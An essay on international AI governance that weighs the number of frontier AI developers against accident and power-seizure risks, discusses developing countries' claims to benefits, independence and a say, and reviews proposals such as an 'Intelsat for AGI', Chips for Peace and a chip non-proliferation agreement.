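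*AGI and World Government* argues for a coalition of democracies over a project governed by the whole world, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. It also argues that replacing one ruler with the representatives of a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. On this view, most of the protection against tyranny comes well before every country has an equal share. But people outside the coalition would gain nothing from its replacing a single ruler unless its members took outsiders' interests into account.

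### Security with several projects

A second reply is that several projects give thieves more chances. A LessWrong reader illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the thief must split their effort, and the chance of success against each falls to 33%. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

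The essay's defenders answered that each project only needs to be secure enough, and they expected that the American government could protect two to five projects to a high standard. They also doubted that a single project would be small. Three laboratories with 100 employees each would have 300 people who might leak secrets, but a government determined to beat China might hire 1,000 people for one project.

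That answer holds only if one government can protect all the projects. The United States could impose the same security rules on five American companies, but it could not do so in twenty countries, some of which would not want American officials in their data centres. Dividing frontier compute among countries would therefore weaken security more than dividing it among companies within one country.

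### How few is too few?

A few developers may be enough to prevent any one of them from dominating. Cotton-Barratt considers a world with three projects instead of one, and thinks that having several could remove much of the concern. They would compete for customers, who would have good enough AI to demand evidence that the developers' systems were honest. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. But the projects might collude, and three would still hold a great deal of power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends spreading powerful capabilities among several parties, but warns that spreading them widely has its own risks.

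An invented example shows how the two dangers trade off. It assumes, as before, that each developer has an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe by error. It also assumes that the risk of someone using frontier AI to seize power is 10% with one developer and 10% divided by *n* with *n* developers, because rivals restrain one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ × (1 − 0.10/*n*). The table also shows results for a seizure risk that starts at 1%, and for the case where every error comes from a flaw that all developers share.

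| Number of developers | Seizure risk starts at 10% | Seizure risk starts at 1% | Seizure risk starts at 10%, errors fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 18.4% | 3.0% |

With a seizure risk of 10%, two developers are safest and three are almost as safe. The second developer adds about two percentage points of error risk but removes five points of seizure risk. The tenth still adds more than a point and a half of error risk but removes only about a tenth of a point of seizure risk. With a seizure risk of 1%, a single developer is safest, because a second would add more error risk than the seizure risk it removed. Two developers become safer than one when the seizure risk exceeds about 4%. Even if it were 50%, the safest number would be only five. So even someone who fears tyranny far more than accidents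 can have no reason to want dozens of frontier developers, unless nearly all of those developers would fail together.

The example assumes that rivals reduce the risk of a seizure of power in proportion to their number, but that risk could stay at 10% if they collude or if one pulls far ahead of the rest. Two developers would then be more dangerous than one, with a total risk of catastrophe of 13.6% rather than 11.8%. The example also treats both kinds of catastrophe as equally bad and assumes that competition does not make each developer more careless.

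The risk also depends on whether companies or governments check each other's power. Irwin and colleagues list six leading developers, four American and two Chinese. If a government can take over any company on its territory, there may be only two independent centres of power. Dividing the 10% seizure risk by two governments instead of six companies gives a total risk of 15.8%. A seventh developer in the United States would raise the total to 17.5%, while one in a third country would raise it only to 16.1%, because it would also add an independent government. Three countries with one developer each would have a total risk of 9.0%. On these assumptions, reducing the number of developers within each leading country would lower the risk more than keeping a third country out.

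### How experts rate the two dangers

Nobody has measured these risks, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how experts compare them. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. For each risk they claimed to know about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

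The experts rated racing and concentration of power almost equally. Under business as usual, competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity and power centralisation 3.47. The average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 16.6% for competitive dynamics (95% confidence interval 12.0–21.6%) and 18.0% for power centralisation (12.1–24.8%). The intervals overlap so much that these estimates give little basis for ranking one risk above the other.

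With precautions, the estimates fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 11% for power centralisation. This fits Forethought's view that regulation could curb much of the racing, while concentrated power would be harder to undo. One expert observed that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which further strengthens their position. The survey did not specify the precautions, though, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

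The categories also match the dispute only loosely. Power centralisation included unfair distribution of benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of inequality rather than a coup. Competitive dynamics meant racing, which can happen with two developers or ten, and the survey did not ask how many frontier developers there should be. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics. Of the 211 who gave their region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America or the Caribbean and two from Africa. People who expect to depend on a foreign developer might fear its power more than this panel did.

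## The case that latecomers are owed capability of their own

Most countries have had little part in deciding how the world should govern AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a United Nations count of 118 countries absent from the main international discussions. Most of them are in the global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

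The panel published its first report in July 2026, the same month that the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chair from El Salvador recalls that many governments were "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

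Governments and civil society groups called that year for a fair share of AI's benefits, freedom from dependence on a foreign power that could withdraw those benefits, and an equal say in decisions that affect everyone. A country could get any one of these without the other two.

### Benefits, independence and a say

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks at the UN together with China, told the Dialogue that it regards AI as mainly a development issue. It hopes AI will improve schools, health care, farming and public administration. Who owns the model matters little for this purpose. The panel reports that AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which saved thousands from blindness. The programme worked because an existing care network ensured that patients got treatment. A country without such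 a network would have gained much less from the same software.

The claim to independence comes from the worry that a supplier could take the benefits away. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards, and it mentions the "coercive power" of withdrawing compute. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) of the United Nations University uses the phrase "dependency with better access" to describe the position of countries that receive compute and standards on terms they cannot set.

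The claim to an equal say is a claim to take part in decisions, separate from any claim to goods. The Group of 77 argued that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. At present, most countries take part by invitation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions when it hosted the G7, a group of rich democracies, in 2026. Other developing countries had to hope that someone else would represent their interests.

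Catastrophic risk makes this claim much stronger. If a model trained in California or Hangzhou could help someone start a pandemic that reached Zambia, Zambians have a stake in whether anyone trains it, even if they never use it. The Group of 77 did not make that argument, and its statement mentions safety only in general terms. Many Americans could make the same complaint, because firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

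### Dependence without interference

Philip Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997) explains why dependence might be wrong even if the supplier behaves well. Pettit counts people as unfree if someone dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests. The slave of a kind master, in the comparison that Cotton-Barratt borrowed from Pettit, is therefore unfree. On a common view, the slave would be free as long as the master didn't interfere.

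Suppose a country's hospitals, tax office and electricity grid all run on a model in a foreign data centre, and the supplier has never cut anyone off. Pettit's account, unlike the common view, implies that the country has still lost freedom, because its government must now stay on good terms with the supplier's government and may change its UN vote or drop a tariff without being threatened. The terms can also change suddenly. The United States dropped its caps on chip exports about four months after announcing them, and the countries concerned had no vote on either decision.

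Pettit's theory does not require countries to be self-sufficient. A tenant does not own the flat, but the landlord's power is not arbitrary if the landlord can evict only through a court and on legal grounds. Similarly, a country could become more independent if it had treaty rights that its supplier could not cancel alone, or several rival suppliers to choose from. Much depends in practice on whether such rights would hold in a crisis.

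Countries can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The panel notes that the developer cannot revoke access to these models and that sensitive data can stay in the country. But users can remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. A country that downloads one model also has no right to the developer's next one.

A country with its own frontier developer would be more independent, but less so than it might expect. According to the panel, several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI each depend on a single company with 80% or more of the world market, such as the Dutch firm ASML for chipmaking machines, TSMC for manufacturing leading chips and Nvidia for designing them. A country with its own data centres would still need these companies' cooperation to replace its chips.

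The following table compares what various offers could do for a latecomer.

| Offer | Share of benefits | Independence | Equal say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if it buys useful services | Only if the payer cannot stop paying at will | No |
| Access to a foreign model | Yes, if the country has the skills and institutions to use it | No, if the supplier can cut it off | No |
| A downloaded model | Yes, on the same condition | For that model but not its successors | No |
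| A frontier developer of its own | Possibly, at great cost | Partly, because it still needs foreign chips | No, though it gains bargaining power |
| A vote on what frontier developers may do | Only indirectly | Only if the vote also covers withdrawal of access | Yes |

Money and access can therefore do much to satisfy latecomers' claim to benefits, less to satisfy their claim to independence, and nothing to give them an equal say. Frontier compute does not provide an equal say either. If Brazil acquired a frontier developer, Bolivia would have no more influence over AI than before, and it would be exposed to the mistakes of one more developer. So the claim to an equal say supports giving countries votes rather than chips. Countries also need money and expertise to use those votes. Schoemaker points out that some governments cannot afford to send anyone to negotiations, and that some delegations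 cannot follow the technical discussion.

Equal national shares of frontier compute therefore have to rest mainly on the claim to independence.

### What governments and civil society asked for in 2026

The Group of 77's requests were mostly for ordinary capability. It asked for permanent support for universities, research centres and regulators, as well as voluntary financing and technology transfer. In another statement, it asked for that transfer on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning more cheaply or easily than the market would provide. It did say at the Dialogue that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape AI, including the capacity to develop it. That wording could cover frontier models, but the statement doesn't mention them.

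The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) has a similar list. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, wants those countries to control how others use their national data to train AI. It also supports a Global Fund on AI, which the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Schoemaker puts the proposed fund at $3 billion. That would have bought about one leading cluster of chips in 2025, and Abecassis and colleagues expected the price to rise nearly sevenfold by 2028. Even if the fund spent everything on one cluster, it could not keep a single project at the frontier for long.

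Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in a list of demands published on 3 July. They have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. The list appears in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), and CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, reproduces the full text. The coalitions call the present course of AI neocolonial because the South supplies low-paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water to an industry that a few American and Chinese companies control.

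The coalitions want other countries to pay for AI infrastructure and locally led models in the South. They also want a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres with a central hub that would give innovators and researchers from developing countries access to public compute. This is the closest they come to requesting frontier capability, but they do not specify how large the models should be, and they describe a shared facility rather than a separate frontier developer for each country. They do not think fairness requires everyone to build everything. In the same statement, they ask AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means holding back from serious possible harms even before the evidence is conclusive, and they demand a moratorium on systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as autonomous weapons and spyware.

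China made its own offer ten days after the Dialogue opened. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders.

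A fuller list appears in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy. The signatories were:

- **Asia, including Russia:** China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Oman
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
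- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Belarus and Serbia

Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined soon afterwards. Neither India nor any European Union country was among these 37 members. 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

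The organisation's priorities are training, joint research, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and support for the UN. The day after the signing, China's president, Xi (2026), promised in *Full text* to give developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also said China would set up centres for AI applications with six regional and international groups, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. This help could be valuable, but none of it would turn a member into a frontier developer.

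Membership also would not give other countries a vote on what Chinese frontier developers may do. Schoemaker describes the organisation as a body for cooperation, with no rule-making role. SESEC asks whether its members, most of which have limited technical capabilities, will simply adopt Chinese standards. Some members may not mind doing so. At the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that countries must first be able to seize AI's opportunities, and that governance should not begin with regulation. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Enkhbayar wanted to develop AI in Mongolia by cooperating with China and others.

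None of these governments or groups asked for a separate national share of frontier compute. The panel expects national security to limit access to the most powerful models, and suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool resources to develop AI. The conflict between fairness and safety is therefore narrower than talk of equal distribution implies. But these requests came before any global limit on frontier compute, and countries that have not tried to reach the frontier may still object if a treaty forbids them to try.

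### How much risk can fairness justify?

Suppose a latecomer wants its own frontier developer for the sake of independence. In the earlier invented example, three developers with an independent 2% risk each had a combined risk of 5.9%. A fourth like them would raise this by about 1.9 percentage points, to 7.8%.

Most of the people exposed to that increase would be citizens of other latecomer countries, since nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. They might also suffer more than people in rich countries. The panel says the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the harm and recover. A government that builds a frontier developer in the name of the world's poor is therefore also risking their lives.

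The expected death toll depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it killed one person in a hundred, an extra 1.9 percentage points of risk would mean about 1.5 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed). The latecomer's independence would have to be worth that much beyond what it could gain from using somebody else's model. People have sometimes accepted terrible losses for national independence, but most of the dead in a war of independence come from the countries that are fighting. Here, nearly all the people at risk would be foreigners who had no choice and did not share in the independence.

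A new developer would add less risk if it shared the flaws of existing developers, and a developer in a third country might make the world safer by restraining the two leading powers. Risk therefore limits a latecomer's claim only to the extent that its entry adds risk overall.

The calculation also counts against the existing developers, because their 5.9% falls on the same people, who never agreed to it either. If an American or Chinese official tells Indonesia that frontier AI is too dangerous for it to build, Indonesia can reply that the official's own country is building it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can lose the standing to condemn an act by doing the same thing themselves, even if their criticism is true. India has long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids other members to acquire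 nuclear weapons.

Xi made this kind of argument in his speech when he urged countries to oppose putting one country's security above that of others and warned against a "new historical injustice in AI". But China is one of the two countries with leading frontier developers, and Chinese developers' mistakes could harm China's partners in the new organisation as easily as American developers' mistakes could.

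The incumbents' lack of standing to object to a newcomer does not make their objection false, since a fourth developer would add the same risk whoever complained about it. Countries without frontier developers could object without hypocrisy. Uruguay, for example, could object both to a new developer in Indonesia and to the existing ones in the United States and China. An international body in which such countries had real votes would have better standing than the incumbents to refuse a newcomer, and it could also tell the incumbents to stop.

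### Asking incumbents to cut back first

The joint statement from the South calls for common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from the 1992 UN climate convention. Under that principle, all countries share a duty to protect the climate, but rich ones should do more because they have emitted more and can afford to. The statement uses the principle to call for funding for Southern AI. A stricter version would require incumbents to reduce the risk they impose before they refuse anyone else a place at the frontier.

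Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate justice, defended a similar order of priority. He thought it unfair to ask poor countries to give up emissions they need for subsistence so that rich countries can keep emitting for luxuries. A national frontier developer is hardly a necessity of life for Indonesia, but neither is a fourth leading developer for the United States.

If the newcomer is as careful as the incumbents, adding it without raising aggregate risk is simple in theory. Suppose three developers each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, for an aggregate risk of 5.9%. If one closes and the newcomer opens with a 2% risk, the aggregate stays the same. Alternatively, all three could stay open and each cut its risk to about 1.3%, which would offset the newcomer's 2%. Both solutions resemble a transfer of carbon permits under a fixed cap.

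The resemblance disappears if the newcomer is less careful. Suppose it has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. If it replaced one of the three incumbents, aggregate risk would rise to 13.6%. Even if all three shut down, the newcomer alone would be more dangerous than they had been together. Since no cutback by the incumbents could offset the risk it adds, the newcomer would have to become safer before fairness could help its case.

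Another difficulty is that many countries could make the same claim. If 20 countries each had a developer with a 2% risk, the total risk would be 33%. To keep the total at 5.9%, each developer would have to cut its risk to 0.3%, and nobody yet knows how to show that a developer meets such a standard. The philosopher John Broome suggested that a lottery can be fair when several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. A lottery for places at the frontier would give each country an equal chance, but it might give a place to a reckless government. Countries could also share a place by running one project together.

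Past conduct matters less in AI policy than in climate policy. Carbon dioxide emitted a century ago still warms the planet and uses up part of what the world can safely emit. A training run that ended without an accident usually leaves no lasting danger, although published weights can. Incumbents therefore owe a cutback mainly because of the risk they impose now. They may also owe something for the labour and resources that the joint statement describes, but they could pay that in money.

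If the incumbents refuse to cut back, the latecomer has a fair complaint against them. But that complaint does not justify going ahead, because doing so would make Uruguay less safe, and Uruguay has put nobody at risk. Latecomers could instead agree to stay out only if the incumbents accept a timetable for reducing risk, which would give the incumbents a reason to act.

### The levelling-down objection

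Telling incumbents to cut back may seem spiteful if latecomers get no frontier developers as a result. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* raises a similar objection to the belief, held by some egalitarians, that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, blinding everyone who can see would be better in one respect, because sighted and blind people would then be equal. Many people conclude that there is nothing good about equality achieved by making some people worse off and no one better off.

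The objection works well against taking ordinary compute from rich countries. If a treaty made German hospitals switch off their diagnostic models because hospitals in Chad had none, it would harm German patients without helping anyone in Chad.

Frontier compute is different because it endangers people who do not own it. If one of three independent developers closes, aggregate risk falls from 5.9% to 4.0% for people in Chad as well as in Germany. Parfit's objection applies to changes that benefit nobody, but this one makes billions of people safer. The closure is more like removing dynamite from a house in a crowded street, which the neighbours have good reason to want even if they never wanted dynamite themselves.

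Latecomers might also gain independence. If a cutback left the leading country less able to dominate other countries, those countries would be freer under Pettit's theory, even without new technology. Parfit also recognised that some egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from unfair treatment, and the levelling-down objection does not apply to their view. Much of the latecomers' complaint is about unfair treatment, since they object to others deciding for them.

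Parfit's objection can still apply in two situations. If all frontier developers share the same flaws, closing one of three may leave the risk of an accident unchanged, while its customers lose a useful service. Frontier models may also produce benefits, such as new medicines, that are worth more than the safety gained by stopping them. The world would probably lose least from the first closure, because the remaining developers could do much of the same work. It would lose far more from closing the last developer, and latecomers would lose whatever they had hoped to receive from it.

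## The case for a restricted frontier with shared benefits

Once a developer has trained a model, people in a hundred countries can use it. Supporters of a restricted frontier would therefore allow only a few developers, under strict control, to train the most capable systems, and would give everyone else access to those systems and a share of the income. In the earlier invented example, three independent developers had a combined risk of 5.9% and ten had 18.3%. If three can serve the whole world, latecomers could get most of the useful products of AI without the extra risk from seven more developers.

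In exchange, latecomers would give up the chance to build their own frontier systems. Whether that is fair depends on what they would receive and who could take it away.

### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three forms of benefit sharing. Leading countries and companies could share development resources, such as compute, data, skilled staff and knowledge of training methods. They could share access to finished systems through apps, interfaces that let other software send requests to a model, or published weights. They could also share money, for instance by pledging profits above some threshold, taxing AI companies to pay for foreign aid, or setting up a global fund that owns shares in those companies and pays out the dividends.

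Sharing development resources can defeat the purpose of restricting the frontier. Dennis and colleagues warn that it may help new developers compete at the frontier, and that the added competition may pressure developers to cut safety testing to release products sooner. Wider access to powerful systems could also help people misuse them. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from misuse and competition could exceed the benefits.

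Suppose a treaty closes three of six frontier developers, each with an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe falls from 11.4% to 5.9%. If the treaty also pays for frontier compute in three latecomer countries, and each starts a developer with the same independent 2% risk, the total returns to 11.4%.

Small amounts of compute would not have this effect. A university running 1,000 H100 processors at 40% of their top speed would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, the level above which one proposal would require international permission. If a country gets its compute through the cloud, the provider can also check what kind of work the chips are doing and cut off anyone who seems to be training a dangerous model.

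Sharing access adds users rather than frontier developers, but many people in poor countries could not make much use of it. Dennis and colleagues calculate that sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to one advanced model and getting a million back cost about $18. That was roughly 9% of a month's GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, although prices were falling quickly. In 2023, only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the T7 think tanks that advise the G7, criticizes foreign providers for largely failing to meet poorer countries' development needs.

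Money is the safest thing to share, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, including electricity and internet cables. But GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter version of the report, says money may not satisfy countries that want self-determination or a part in developing AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use any form of benefit sharing to pressure the recipients.

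### The members of an Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a detailed plan for a restricted frontier, including a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wrote it to give governments something concrete to start from if they suddenly became interested. He expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to develop it further.

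MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. An AI project would have to keep more secrets from its own members than Intelsat did, though, because leaked AI technology, unlike a leaked satellite design, could cause a global catastrophe.

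The United States would found the project with eight other countries. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for AI chips. MacAskill wants democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the Americans, because they would have more bargaining power together. They could, for example, threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to supply China instead. Taiwan would not be a founder, which would make it easier for China to join. China and all other countries could become ordinary members by buying shares.

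### The ban on outside training

Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model without the project's approval. That is about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. To get approval, a developer would have to let the project verify that its model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as researchers learned more.

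Countries that did not join would be "in good standing" if they observed the same limit and did not commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. They could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and would receive a fraction of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the conditions would lose all of this, and members would refuse to trade with them in anything related to AI.

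The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. That would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill would accept this in return for a lead so large that the project could pause for months when its systems became dangerous. Barnett and Scher, who expect loss of control by default, would presumably see reaching AGI sooner as a serious drawback.

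Under the invented figures used earlier, merging six developers into one would cut the risk of a catastrophic error from 11.4% to 2%. If two Chinese developers stayed out, the risk would be 5.9%, although a share of the profits might give them less reason to race. The merged project's larger training runs could also push its own risk above 2%.

A lone project would also concentrate power. In the earlier example with a 10% seizure risk, the total risk was 11.8% with one developer and 8.8% with two. A single project would match the lower figure only if its internal checks cut the chance of a seizure from 10% to about 7%. Its rules on voting and control therefore matter a great deal for safety as well as fairness.

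### Dividing the shares

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Each founder would invest in proportion to its share. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. The project would reserve the remaining 10% for countries in good standing.

Countries would share half of this reserve equally and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose 150 countries qualify, with a combined population of 6 billion. A country of 60 million would get 5% ÷ 150, or 0.033%, from the equal half. Because it has a hundredth of the eligible population, it would get another 0.05% from the other half, for a total of about 0.08%.

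The table below compares that country with a much smaller and a much larger one, using an invented figure of $1 trillion for the profit the project makes and pays out in a year.

| Population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total equity | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.033% | 0.0005% | 0.034% | $564 |
| 60 million | 0.033% | 0.050% | 0.083% | $14 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.033% | 1.167% | 1.200% | $9 |

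The half split equally among countries greatly favors tiny ones, whose citizens would each receive about forty times as much as people in the country of 60 million. The American share would be about $1,500 per person, but the United States would have invested to get it, while the countries in the reserve would have paid nothing. The whole reserve would pay out $100 billion a year, over thirty times the $3 billion proposed for the UN's Global Fund on AI. If the profit were only $10 billion, however, people in the country of 60 million would get 14 cents each.

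Other terms are less generous. MacAskill's summary of the plan offers countries in good standing cheap access to AI, but his draft treaty only lets them buy it, without stating a price. Setting prices is not one of the major decisions that need a special majority, so the United States could probably set them with its own votes.

The draft would also let only members buy "frontier chips (e.g. H100s or better)". That is much stricter than the ban on large training runs requires. The university with 1,000 H100s would take decades to reach the threshold, yet it could not buy even one such chip if its country had not joined. Nor could a hospital buy one to run a downloaded model. Someone might combine small batches of chips into a large cluster, but banning all sales to non-members is a crude way to prevent that. It would deny latecomers some of the ordinary capability that the Group of 77 requested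 in 2026.

### Votes for countries in the reserve

Votes in the project would generally follow equity. If that rule covered the reserve, the country of 60 million would have 0.08% of the votes, and the United States would have more than 600 times as many. But the draft treaty is unclear on whether the reserve carries votes. It explicitly denies votes only to companies and individuals, which suggests that countries in the reserve might have them. Yet it lists "influence over the decisions" among the things members receive beyond what non-members get, and it gives non-members a fraction of the profits without mentioning a vote. The likelier reading is that non-members' shares would entitle them to profits but not votes.

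They would have no seat on the board of governors in any case, because only countries that provided more than 1% of the investment would get one. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the project had to raise that much, a seat would cost more than $10 billion.

Even a vote would give these countries little power. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and deciding whether a country is in good standing. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass these decisions against everyone else, and the United States could block any of them by itself.

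The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted the two-thirds only among voting shares, the United States would have 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, meaning six of the nine. The draft treaty omits that condition and would need to include it for the other founders to have a dependable check on the United States.

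### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides voting to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for them. If it is technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

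An American president who wanted the weights for a coup would therefore need help from five other governments. The protection would be weaker once a model was in use, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run it. A government that seized a data centre might also find a way to disable the switch. Still, such checks might well reduce the risk of a seizure by the three percentage points needed in the invented example.

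The project would not give countries outside the founding group a switch or any part of the weights. Brazil and Nigeria would have to trust that at least one founder would act on their behalf.

### An admitted injustice

MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, about 9% of humanity. They would qualify because they share secrets with the United States or can disrupt the supply of chips. Zambia can do neither, so it would not qualify, no matter how badly an engineered pandemic might hurt it.

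MacAskill defends the arrangement as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, since the likely alternative is that one country makes all the decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the overview of his plan, explains that countries other than the United States would have real influence over only a few decisions, which should make the project easier to agree on and quicker to act. He also intends the treaty to be temporary, with members required to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

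The defence is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. The United States might well refuse to join a project in which it could be outvoted on everyday business. It is harder to believe that it would refuse because Kenyan universities could buy a few hundred chips, or because the treaty capped the price of access. Amending such terms would help latecomers without much reducing American control or safety.

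Making the treaty temporary may not help latecomers much either. By the time the members renegotiated it, the founders might already have superintelligence, and countries outside the project would have even less bargaining power than now.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement between countries that would leave frontier development to companies and have governments regulate them. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear energy. Member countries would commit to holding frontier developers on their territory to common safety standards, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and preventing countries outside the agreement from undercutting it. They would negotiate the standards together and write them into their own laws, and experts from an international body and other members would check that they had done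 so. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe would give recipients more influence than MacAskill would. Poorer members would lead in deciding what to ask for, and could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, compute reserved for running them, training for local experts and cash. They would also help shape the rest of the agreement from the start. O'Keefe argues that the offer must be ambitious, partly because China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

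The agreement would not limit the number of frontier developers. A company in Indonesia could in principle train frontier models if it met the same standards as an American one, so the scheme better respects latecomers' claim to independence. Its safety depends on how strict the standards are. By the earlier arithmetic, the standards would have to cut each developer's risk from 2% to 0.6% to make ten developers as safe as three. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems the standards would have to cover.

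O'Keefe also warns that a country could accept compute and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Benefits that depend on a continuing service, such as access over the internet, would avoid this because the supplier could withdraw them, but for the same reason they would leave the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield would use the chip supply to enforce the rules of the International AI Agency, the proposed inspectorate. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, so the agreement could start with very few participants. Participants would register each chip, track who owned it and audit a random sample.

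Belfield mentions that manufacturers could limit how fast exported chips communicate with one another. This would make it hard to combine thousands of them for frontier training, but a hospital or university could still use them for ordinary work. Latecomers would benefit because exporters could sell these chips to countries that they would not trust with a frontier cluster. This is a better answer to the problem of small batches than refusing to sell any chips.

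On its own, the agreement would let any certified country that could afford the chips build up frontier compute. Belfield also proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, which would restrict the frontier by gradually absorbing the other projects. One precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contributed more money received more technology and earlier deliveries. That is a reasonable way to pay for a weapon, but it gives the poorest countries the least.

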